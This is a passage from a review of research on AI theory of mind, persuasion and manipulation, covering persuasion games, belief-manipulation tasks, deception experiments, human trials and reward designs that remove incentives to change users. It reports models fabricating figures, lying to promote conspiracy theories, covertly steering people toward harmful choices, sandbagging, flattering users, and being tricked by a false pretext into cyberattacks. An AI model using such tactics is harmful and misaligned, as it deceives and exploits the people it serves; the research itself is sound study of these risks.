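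The target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learned all the effects, it would switch to another that the persuader doesn't want either. But if it learns two particular facts and nothing else, it will choose the persuader's proposal. The game does not let persuaders report false effects, so they have to win by choosing which true ones to reveal.

In a made-up game that follows these rules, the target cares about saving money, student choice and animals. It scores each proposal by the number of good effects it knows about minus the number of bad ones. The persuader wants proposal A.

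| Proposal | Good or bad effects the target knows | Effects it doesn't know | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Saves money | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | None | Saves money, widens choice | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Saves money | Worse for animals | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader should say that A saves money and that C is worse for animals, and not mention B. But if the target didn't care about animals, these two facts would leave A and C tied at 1, and the target would stick with C because it breaks ties in favour of its earlier choice. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target wants as well as what it knows.

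In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see all of this on the screen and can win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to find it out through conversation. The target is a bot that answers questions honestly but never volunteers information. Its decision changes only when new facts change its scores, so flattery and emotional appeals don't work on it.

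A persuader could also win by luck. Two of the nine facts are needed to win, two would spoil the game, and the other five make no difference. If a persuader discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both facts needed to win. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues used 10% as a cautious threshold for doing better than chance.

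In the revealed condition, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78% of its games, while people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29%, which was not significantly different from their score when they had the information. The model did not do significantly better than the 10% threshold in the hidden condition, though its exact score is unclear because different figures in the paper imply 10% and 18%. Some of the 124 human participants won every game, while others never won.

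The models failed mainly because they didn't ask enough questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, but no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose to 20% by the third message and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

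Small follow-up tests of 20 games each suggest that this weakness was easy to fix. A hint about asking questions did not help much, but an example of a well-played game raised o1-preview's success rate from 20% to 60%. When the researchers replaced free conversation with a choice between asking and disclosing, the model won 80% of its games, about as many as when it had the information from the start. It could use the answers well once it had them, so its main problem was failing to ask.

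### Persuading people instead of a bot

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the bot with human targets. In one experiment, the targets played a character with assigned likes and dislikes. In another, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

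| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 had the same problem as o1-preview when its target was the bot. With human targets, it did at least as well as human persuaders even in the hidden condition, although it asked fewer than one question per game. In the revealed condition, it did significantly better than human persuaders in both experiments.

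The human targets were open to persuasion that would not have worked on the bot. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 persuaded the human targets 51% of the time, but its facts would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

Some of the difference is harmless. People may volunteer what they care about without being asked, and if two proposals look equally good, they may go along with the persuader. But o3 also tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. It made things up too. In one published game against the bot, it claimed that a proposal's effect on safety was about ten points and its other effects only about three, although the game gave no sizes for these effects. The bot ignored these numbers, but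 a person might have believed them.

The game also shows how someone can lose out without hearing anything false. A target who chooses the persuader's proposal always misses another that they would have preferred if they had known all the facts. In the experiment with assigned values, targets earned a dollar each time they chose the best proposal for their character, and their bonuses averaged nine cents. They almost never chose worse than the bot would have with the same information. Their losses therefore came mostly from what persuaders left out, and better reasoning about the facts they had would not have helped much.

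Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without a planning theory of mind. They suggest that it relies on associations between cues and tactics and may have no model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. They acknowledge that o3's poor results against the bot could have other causes, such as limited planning or memory, or the difficulty of talking to an uncooperative partner.

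Information about a person may help a model persuade them. In the two experiments with human targets combined, o3 won about 48% of its games in the hidden condition and 75% in the revealed condition, while human persuaders won about 36% and 44%. These totals are rough because the researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly those in which the target's first choice did not fit their assigned or stated values. In the experiment with people's own values, they kept only 41 of o3's 166 games. When they restored the excluded games, o3 no longer benefited significantly from having the information.

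### Changing beliefs without conversation

An AI system can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models move characters and objects around a simulated building. Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could send Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move the machine to the lobby while he can't see it.

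Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs. For example, the model might have to make Ava wrongly think that Liam knows where the machine is. Some tasks combine up to three such goals, so a move that achieves one can undo another.

The researchers gave 600 tasks to six models and had 40 people attempt 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag interface. The models also did a spectator's version of each task, in which they read a story where the goals had already been met and answered questions about who believed what. The percentages below come from the study's counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

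| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Created the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score as a spectator but was much worse than GPT-5 at creating beliefs. A high score on questions about characters in a story can therefore be a poor guide to whether a model could manage what those characters believe. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but often succeeded on different tasks. It created the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it had answered the questions incorrectly, and failed to do so in 62 where it had answered them correctly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

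GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants. Its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, which may mean it relied partly on the task's wording. The human score is also a modest standard, because it comes from online participants who had passed two simple practice tasks and may not have been very motivated.

People and all the models did better when the goal was to create a true belief rather than a false one. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging, since it suggests that models may be better at informing people than at deceiving them. But creating a false belief is naturally harder, because it requires hiding something. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other strong models, so it may shrink as models improve.

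GPT-5's success is compatible with o3's failure to persuade the bot, because the characters in the building always did as they were told and GPT-5 knew what each of them had seen. Its task was more like the revealed condition of MindGames, with more steps. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern at hide-and-seek. The models in these studies seem better at planning around a state of mind they already know than at discovering one for themselves.

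Real people are harder to direct than the characters in the building, and they can check with each other what they have been told. The researchers also told the models which false beliefs to create, so the study measures ability but doesn't test whether a model would deceive anyone without being told to.

### Giving a persuader a model of its opponent

Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, tested more directly whether theory of mind makes a language model more persuasive. In debates where one language model tries to change another's opinion, they gave the persuader a model of its opponent and kept everything else the same.

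The persuader first lists three objections that its opponent might hold. A separate program then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the opponent agrees with each one. In one example, the persuader argues against the office of vice president of the United States. The three objections are that the vice president supports the president's work, takes over if the president dies, and casts deciding votes in the Senate. The program estimates the opponent's agreement with them at 8, 7 and 4 out of 8, respectively. A persuader with these estimates might begin with the Senate claim, which its opponent seems least certain about.

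To measure persuasion, the researchers ask the opponent before and after the debate how much it agrees with the claim and with its opposite, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They combine the two answers as follows:

0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

If the opponent starts at 1 for the claim and 3 for its opposite, and ends at 2 for both, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a shift of 25 percentage points. Asking about both the claim and its opposite corrects for language models' tendency to agree with contradictory statements.

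Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, rewarding them for shifting the opponent's opinion. They trained each model once with the information about its opponent and once without. The table shows the average shift in percentage points.

| Persuader | Before this training | Trained without opponent information | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.76 | 14.60 | 17.48 |
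| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.37 | 21.76 | 24.35 |

The information raised each model's average by a little under three points, or about 20% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. Han and colleagues report a gain of 26%, which does not match these averages. The opponent model helped in 13 of the 18 combinations of persuader, opponent and source of topics. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the version of Qwen trained without it did better on all three sets of topics.

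The gain seems to come from knowing how strongly the opponent holds each objection. Against the opponent used in training, the Qwen model averaged a shift of 14.7 points when it trained without information about its opponent. The average was 11.9 when it trained with only the list of objections, and 19.2 when it also had the estimates of agreement. Replacing the estimates with the opponent's actual answers raised the average only to 19.4, so the estimates were nearly as useful as the answers themselves.

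The models also had to learn to use information about the opponent. Giving the same information to models without this training made little difference. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 10.2 to 11.7, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. This fits the gap between having information about others and acting on it in other tests of theory of mind, and shows that training can narrow that gap.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a model of another mind can make a language model more persuasive, because the experiment compares the same language model with and without such a model. But the opponents were also language models, which may respond to arguments differently from people. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged the opponent's final attitude, and their judgements matched the opponent's own report 78% of the time. This suggests the reported attitudes fit what the opponents wrote,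 but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the experts.

The result also provides little evidence about the danger that Gorman and Armstrong describe. The persuader had estimates of what its opponent believed, but no list of its biases or weaknesses. After training, the Qwen model made more concessions, looked more often for common ground, and relied less on rhetoric and social appeals. This seems closer to good arguing than to exploitation. However, the researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training, so they can't tell how much of the change came from the information about the opponent.

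### Deception tasks

Researchers have also tested whether models can deceive someone when a task gives them a reason to. In Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), a model is in a house with a burglar and has to choose between an honest action and a deceptive one, such as directing him to the wrong room. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option 98% of the time, and ChatGPT 90%. In another version, where the deception was a false label, the rates were 100% for GPT-4 and 98% for ChatGPT. All the models did poorly on versions that involved second-order beliefs.

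Models that did better on false-belief tasks tended to do better at deception, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67 for the two versions. This is weak evidence that one ability causes the other, because more capable models tend to do better at most tasks. The scenario also makes deception fairly easy, because the burglar is ignorant and there is an obvious reason to mislead him.

Newer models can do considerably more. Most of Slater and colleagues' tasks require a model to take a series of actions to create a false belief. The newer models tested did about as well with second-order beliefs as with first-order ones, whereas the older models did worse. *AVCORP* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and resist deception, cites a finding that leading models deceive other AI agents when doing so serves an objective.

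Some researchers define deception in a way that requires a theory of mind. *AVCORP* describes a deceiver as reasoning one level above its target. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) compares agents that represent another's beliefs with agents that act only on their own preferences, and treats the second kind as unable to deceive. Under such definitions, no experiment could find deception without a theory of mind. The lie told by Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot would not count as deception if it was only a habit, although customers would be just as misled.

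Experiments that change what the other party knows are more informative. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran controlled experiments with guessing games and stock trading on two families of open models. Some behaviour looked deceptive but did not come from the mechanism researchers might have assumed. In other cases, changing what the other party knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer. This is good evidence that some models take the other party's knowledge into account when they deceive. Shkolnikov adds that such a mechanism would not show that the deception originated with the model, since the goal or strategy may have come from elsewhere, such as the prompt.

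### Ability, effort and artificial targets

When researchers compare different models, they can't easily separate theory of mind from general ability. In the revealed condition of MindGames, o1-preview won 78% of its games, while GPT-4o and the Llama models, given the same information about the target, won 20% or less. Much of o1-preview's advantage probably came from being better at working out which facts to disclose. The ToMAP experiment avoids this problem by comparing a model with itself, so it is more useful than a correlation across models.

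ToMAP has a smaller problem of the same kind. The persuader with information about its opponent also came to write longer private reasoning before each message, which could explain some of its success. Researchers could check this by giving the persuader a different opponent's attitudes, so that it had just as much to think about but the information was wrong. If its advantage disappeared, the benefit must have come from knowing this particular opponent.

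Artificial targets are a more serious limitation, because the choice of target can reverse the result. Human persuaders beat o3 when the target was an uncooperative bot that had to be questioned, but not when the target was a person. A bot that responds only to relevant facts can test whether a persuader understands the bot's information and preferences, but not how well that persuader would do with someone who volunteers information, trusts confidently stated numbers, or changes their values during the conversation.

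## How far AI systems sway people, and whether knowing the person helps

Researchers can't learn from artificial targets how strongly an AI system sways people, so they have also run large trials on human participants. Most of these trials measure how far people's beliefs or choices moved, but telling fair persuasion from manipulation also requires knowing what the researchers told the system to do and what it said.

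### Against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Across all the experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

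The AI models moved people about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. By the same measure, ordinary members of the public moved people 4.7 points, professional charity canvassers 6.9, the top performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Most of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI did.

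The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

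The researchers had told the AI to provide information, so this is closer to persuasion than to manipulation, though not an ideal kind, because nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. The study also gives little sign that reading the other person matters. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than if the researchers had assigned them one.

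In another experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what donations achieve, increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence.

However, changing people's attitudes does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective way to get people to sign a petition.

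Most of the effect on attitudes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Persuading people of things that are false

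In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed the theory with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The models had permission to lie in every condition except the one in the third row.

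| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When allowed to lie, these models were about as good at spreading doubtful theories as at correcting them. Much of what they said to promote the theories was deceptive. When they argued for a theory, 41% of Claude's checkable claims were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

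Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it didn't promote the theory and often argued against it. When it did promote the theory, it still raised belief, apparently by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context, much as a woman might list real plane crashes to keep her brother at home. A rule against false statements would therefore reduce manipulation but not prevent all of it.

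The effect was fairly easy to reverse, at least straight away. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this left them 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Arguments against a theory strongly affected the social media posts they wrote and said they would share, while arguments for it had little effect.

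### Systems told to manipulate

Google DeepMind researchers tried to measure manipulation itself. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

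- They talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as moving their money into the risky fund. The researchers told it not to invent facts or deceive.
- They talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency.
- They read a set of cards that favoured one side.

The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side crossed over, calculated from the study's counts.

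| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Some participants also acted on their new views. In the finance task, 62% of those who had talked to the model told to manipulate staked a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In the policy task, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%, but donations did not differ significantly. In the health task, the model had no significant effect on what people did.

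How often Gemini used manipulative tactics was a poor guide to how well it swayed people. Another language model checked each of Gemini's replies about public policy for eight such tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the model with only a hidden goal. The model told to manipulate did not change significantly more minds on policy, but it did better at changing people's choice of supplement and at strengthening a preference they already had for one of the funds.

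People changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. This doesn't establish that frightening people backfires, because a model may use fear when someone is already resisting. The counts of these tactics are also rough, since the model that checked for them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

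The comparison with cards is a greater weakness. A person who talks to a chatbot can ask questions and hear more arguments, which alone might explain much of the difference. The health cards, which quoted reviews from supposed users, were also more convincing than the others, and this may partly explain why the model seemed less effective on health. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who moved, whether or not the model had manipulated them.

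The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on policy and health, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons appear to combine people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the differences may reflect how people in each country generally respond to such experiments. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from the UK or the US holds elsewhere.

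*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a better comparison, a neutral AI assistant, but had only 233 participants. They considered imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The neutral assistant tried to help them. A second assistant secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

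| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. Most definitions of manipulation include covertly steering someone towards a choice that is bad for them, so this is more direct evidence of manipulation than a shift in opinion about a policy. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money.

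The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 13% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had only a hidden aim, compared with 29% when it also had the list of tactics. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful.

These two studies suggest that a model given only a goal, with no special instruction in human weaknesses, can mislead people. It may have learned the usual tactics from training text about selling. But the studies are a weak test of Gorman and Armstrong's claim about knowledge of irrationality, because that claim concerns a system that has information about a particular person's irrational tendencies. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

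### Whether personal details help

A persuader with a good theory of mind would choose arguments to suit the listener's beliefs and wants. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this by giving models information about people in advance, and their results conflict.

The best-known result suggesting that knowing the person helps comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), a preprint in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had demographic information about them. Compared with debates between humans, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.7% higher when GPT-4 had this information and 21.3% higher when it did not, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Human debaters did not gain significantly from having the information.

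*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the published version of 2025 had 900 participants and found a very similar increase of 81.2%. It also gives GPT-4 a "success rate" of 64.4%, which appears to be the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. This figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters and does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of the people it talked to.

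The 81.7% compares GPT-4 with humans, so it combines the effect of personal information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 removes that advantage and gives about 1.5, so the information itself raised the odds by roughly 50%. That would be a substantial effect, but the estimate is imprecise because each condition had only 150 debates.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They personalised the conversations in three ways. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. Others had been trained on past conversations together with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used all of this to choose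 the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies depend on understanding the listener: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Both did worse than the simple instruction. The strategies may be weak, or the models may have been bad at them.

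The size of the trials may explain part of the conflict. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 150 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6.5 points. It would usually miss an effect of half a point, and any statistically significant result would exaggerate that effect. The larger study is therefore the better guide to the average effect of personalisation on political opinions.

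Other recent results are also inconclusive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written for the reader's demographic group raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong group did worst in both. Guessing wrong about someone may therefore reduce persuasion more than guessing right increases it, at least when the reader can tell that the message was meant for someone else.

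Chatbots now often remember users between conversations, and evidence on how this affects their influence is only beginning to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared ordinary chatbots with ones personalised using either a memory of the user or the user's survey answers. Over several sessions, neither kind of personalisation affected how competent or appropriate people found the chatbot, or how much they regretted their decisions or what they had shared. These self-reports may not reveal manipulation, since Sabour's participants mostly found the manipulative assistants helpful. Two other projects could provide better evidence. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains persuasive conversations with 770 Italians in four waves, and *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracks people's beliefs from turn to turn, including beliefs about real decisions such as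 whether to leave a job.

### What a small effect leaves open

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites a distinction between three ways to personalize a message: signalling that it is meant for the user, giving the user information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever determines their behaviour. Only content matching needs much of a theory of mind, and demographic details are a poor basis for it, because knowing someone's age and party is very different from knowing what they think. Demographic details are also a poor guide to who is easy to persuade. Costello and colleagues found that age, race, religiosity and political identity were not reliably associated with how far a model could persuade someone, but trust in AI was.

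A persuader could gain almost nothing from demographic details and a good deal from asking a single question, as an invented example shows. Suppose a town wants to charge people for driving into the centre. Half of the opponents object to the cost, and the other half think the buses could not cope. An argument moves a person 12 points if it answers their own objection and 4 points if it answers the other one. A persuader who guesses at random picks the right objection 50% of the time and moves people 8 points on average. If knowing each person's age and sex raises that accuracy to 55%, the average rises to 8.4 points. If the persuader instead asks people for their objection and they answer truthfully, the average rises to 12.

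| What the persuader does | Answers the person's own objection | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one objection at random | 50% | 8.0 points |
| Guesses from age and sex | 55% | 8.4 points |
| Asks the person first | 100% | 12.0 points |
| Answers both objections | 100% | About 12 points |

Demographic details add 0.4 points here, about as much as personalisation added in the 2025 experiments, while asking the person adds 4. But a persuader who answers both objections does as well as one who asks, without knowing anything about the person. A model that writes 300 words in a second can easily do this. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of claims may matter so much because someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that appeals to them. Giving more arguments may therefore substitute for theory of mind.

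The 2025 experiments tested more than demographics, because some of the models could read people's own reasons for their opinions. This information helped very little, which is evidence against the view that persuaders need to know the listener's mind. However, the models without it could learn the same reasons from the person's replies during the conversation. The experiments measured the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, and had no group in which the model could learn nothing about them.

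The closest comparison group read a single 200-word message. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, but they also lasted longer and contained more information, so the difference does not show how much the models gained from responding to the person.

Political issues may also be unusually easy for a persuader who knows nothing about the listener, because the main arguments about immigration or taxes are public and fairly few. A fraudster who wants a widower's savings cannot achieve much by listing general facts about investment, and may need to know that the widower is lonely, distrusts his bank, or promised his wife to look after their son. This would fit the tentative sign in MindGames that o3 did better when it had such information about its human targets.

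### A trial that would separate the two

Researchers could measure the value of understanding a person separately from the value of demographic details. An interviewer model with no side to argue would first ask every participant the same open questions about a decision. A second model would then write each of them an argument of fixed length, with a fixed number of claims. The researchers would randomly assign what this model could see:

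- nothing about the participant
- the participant's demographic details
- the participant's own interview
- the interview of a stranger with the same demographic details and the same initial opinion

Because every participant would have had the same experience of being listened to, any advantage of using the participant's own interview rather than a stranger's would have to come from knowing about that individual, as with the swapped attitudes suggested for ToMAP. The fixed length matters because a persuader with room to answer only one objection has to pick the right one. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, the trial would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 6,300 in each group for a 1-point difference.

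This would show whether information about a person's beliefs helps, but a model could use that information by simply repeating what the person had said. To test whether the model can infer beliefs, researchers could also give participants a private questionnaire about beliefs that the interview did not cover. The model would estimate these answers from the interview. The researchers would then give some persuaders its estimates for the participant and others its estimates for the stranger. If the persuaders with estimates for the participant were more persuasive, the model would have worked out something useful that the person never told it.

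The same design could distinguish persuasion from manipulation if the decision had a best answer for each participant, such as which of several loans would cost them least. Half of the persuaders would argue for that loan and half for a worse one. Participants would use play money and get a full explanation afterwards. If knowing the participant helped both groups of persuaders equally, it would be a general aid to persuasion. A larger benefit for those arguing for the worse loan would support Gorman and Armstrong's argument, which still lacks evidence from real people.

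## How to use a model of the user's mind without exploiting it

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) surveys how theory of mind could help or hinder efforts to make language models act in line with human values. In one of its examples, a user who types "Help me file my tax return" may want an adviser, help with the form, or an explanation of how tax returns work. An assistant that can tell which of these the user wants is more useful, so developers are unlikely to give up theory of mind just because it could also help a system manipulate people.

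### What developers want it for

People are often bad at telling a computer what they want, and a system that infers their goals saves them from spelling everything out. It can also adapt to each person, whereas training on feedback from thousands of people tends to make a model treat everyone alike. But a wrong guess can do harm once an assistant can act on it. Street imagines an assistant that takes a user's frustration with their boss as a request to send a resignation email. Another user says how much they want an expensive new car, and the assistant buys it when they only wanted to open a savings account.

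A good teacher leaves out what a pupil already knows and slows down where the pupil is lost. A language model could do the same, but it could also give some people worse answers. Street cites evidence that models answer less accurately when the user seems less knowledgeable, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. An assistant can also serve people badly by pleasing them. For example, a voter may want to choose the candidate who would do most for her town but prefer answers that never challenge her political biases. The better an assistant predicts her reactions, the more easily it can give her answers that she likes but that leave her with the wrong candidate.

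Theory of mind could also help groups. An assistant working with several co-writers might foresee how one will read another's comment and suggest softening it. In a negotiation, though, the same skill gives one side an advantage. Street describes simulations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues in which programs that reasoned one step further about the other side ("I think that you think that I think") did consistently better, up to about five steps. Most people can't follow more than five, so someone bargaining against a more capable assistant might lose out without seeing how.

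AI agents may need theory of mind to defend themselves. *AVCORP* cites a case in which attackers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, and Claude then carried out their attacks. An agent that considered why a stranger wanted it to believe this might have refused. Arguably, defenders would gain more from this ability than attackers, because a defender only has to recognise a hostile aim, while a deceiver has to keep up a story and adapt it. This is plausible for a long fraud but less so for a single lie, because an attacker can tell the same lie to thousands of agents and needs only one to believe it.

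Theory of mind might also improve training. When someone prefers one answer to another, the usual methods record the choice but not the reason. Suppose a man asks about a mole on his arm and prefers the more reassuring of two answers. He may have found it clearer, or he may have been frightened. A system that could tell the difference would learn more from his choice, and might notice when his preference changed with his mood. But it would still need a normative assumption to decide whether an answer he chose out of fear is one he really wants.

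### Withholding knowledge of people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong's advice to keep information about biases away from a system would at best delay exploitation. It is also hard to apply to language models, which learn about human weakness from their training text. Developers would have to remove most psychology and most novels from that text, and the resulting model would be worse at warning people about scams.

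Developers could more easily withhold facts about a particular user, for example by not letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations. This would make long-term manipulation harder, but Litvak and Leqi's results suggest that it would also lead to more harmful advice. And a chatbot without a memory can still infer a lot about someone from a few messages.

### Rewards that ignore changes to the user

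A different approach lets the system know whatever it likes about the user but gives it nothing to gain from changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with a diagram of how a system's choices lead to its reward. For a recommender that earns a point per click, a simple version has two routes:

- recommendation → what the user is offered → click
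- recommendation → what the user prefers → click

The first route is the service the company wants to provide. The second gives the recommender an incentive to change the user. Farquhar and colleagues call the user's preferences a "delicate" part of the world because it is hard to specify which preferences a person ought to have, and easy to do harm by changing them deliberately. They therefore remove the second route from the reward calculation rather than try to reward the right preferences.

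Ordinary training looks for the action a that earns the most when preferences respond to it. If U is the total reward and Z(a) is what the user's preferences would be after a, it maximises U(a, Z(a)). A path-specific objective chooses a default action d and maximises

U(a, Z(d))

The system is still rewarded for the user's clicks, but designers calculate that reward using the preferences the user would have had under a default policy. The default might be one the designers trust, such as recommending at random. Designers who can't simulate those preferences can estimate how they would drift on their own, or treat them as fixed at their present values.

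In the earlier illustration from Kasirzadeh and Evans, a click-counting recommender showed a left-wing user seven right-wing articles, which raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. If the objective freezes the user's preferences at the start, the recommender gets no credit for this increase.

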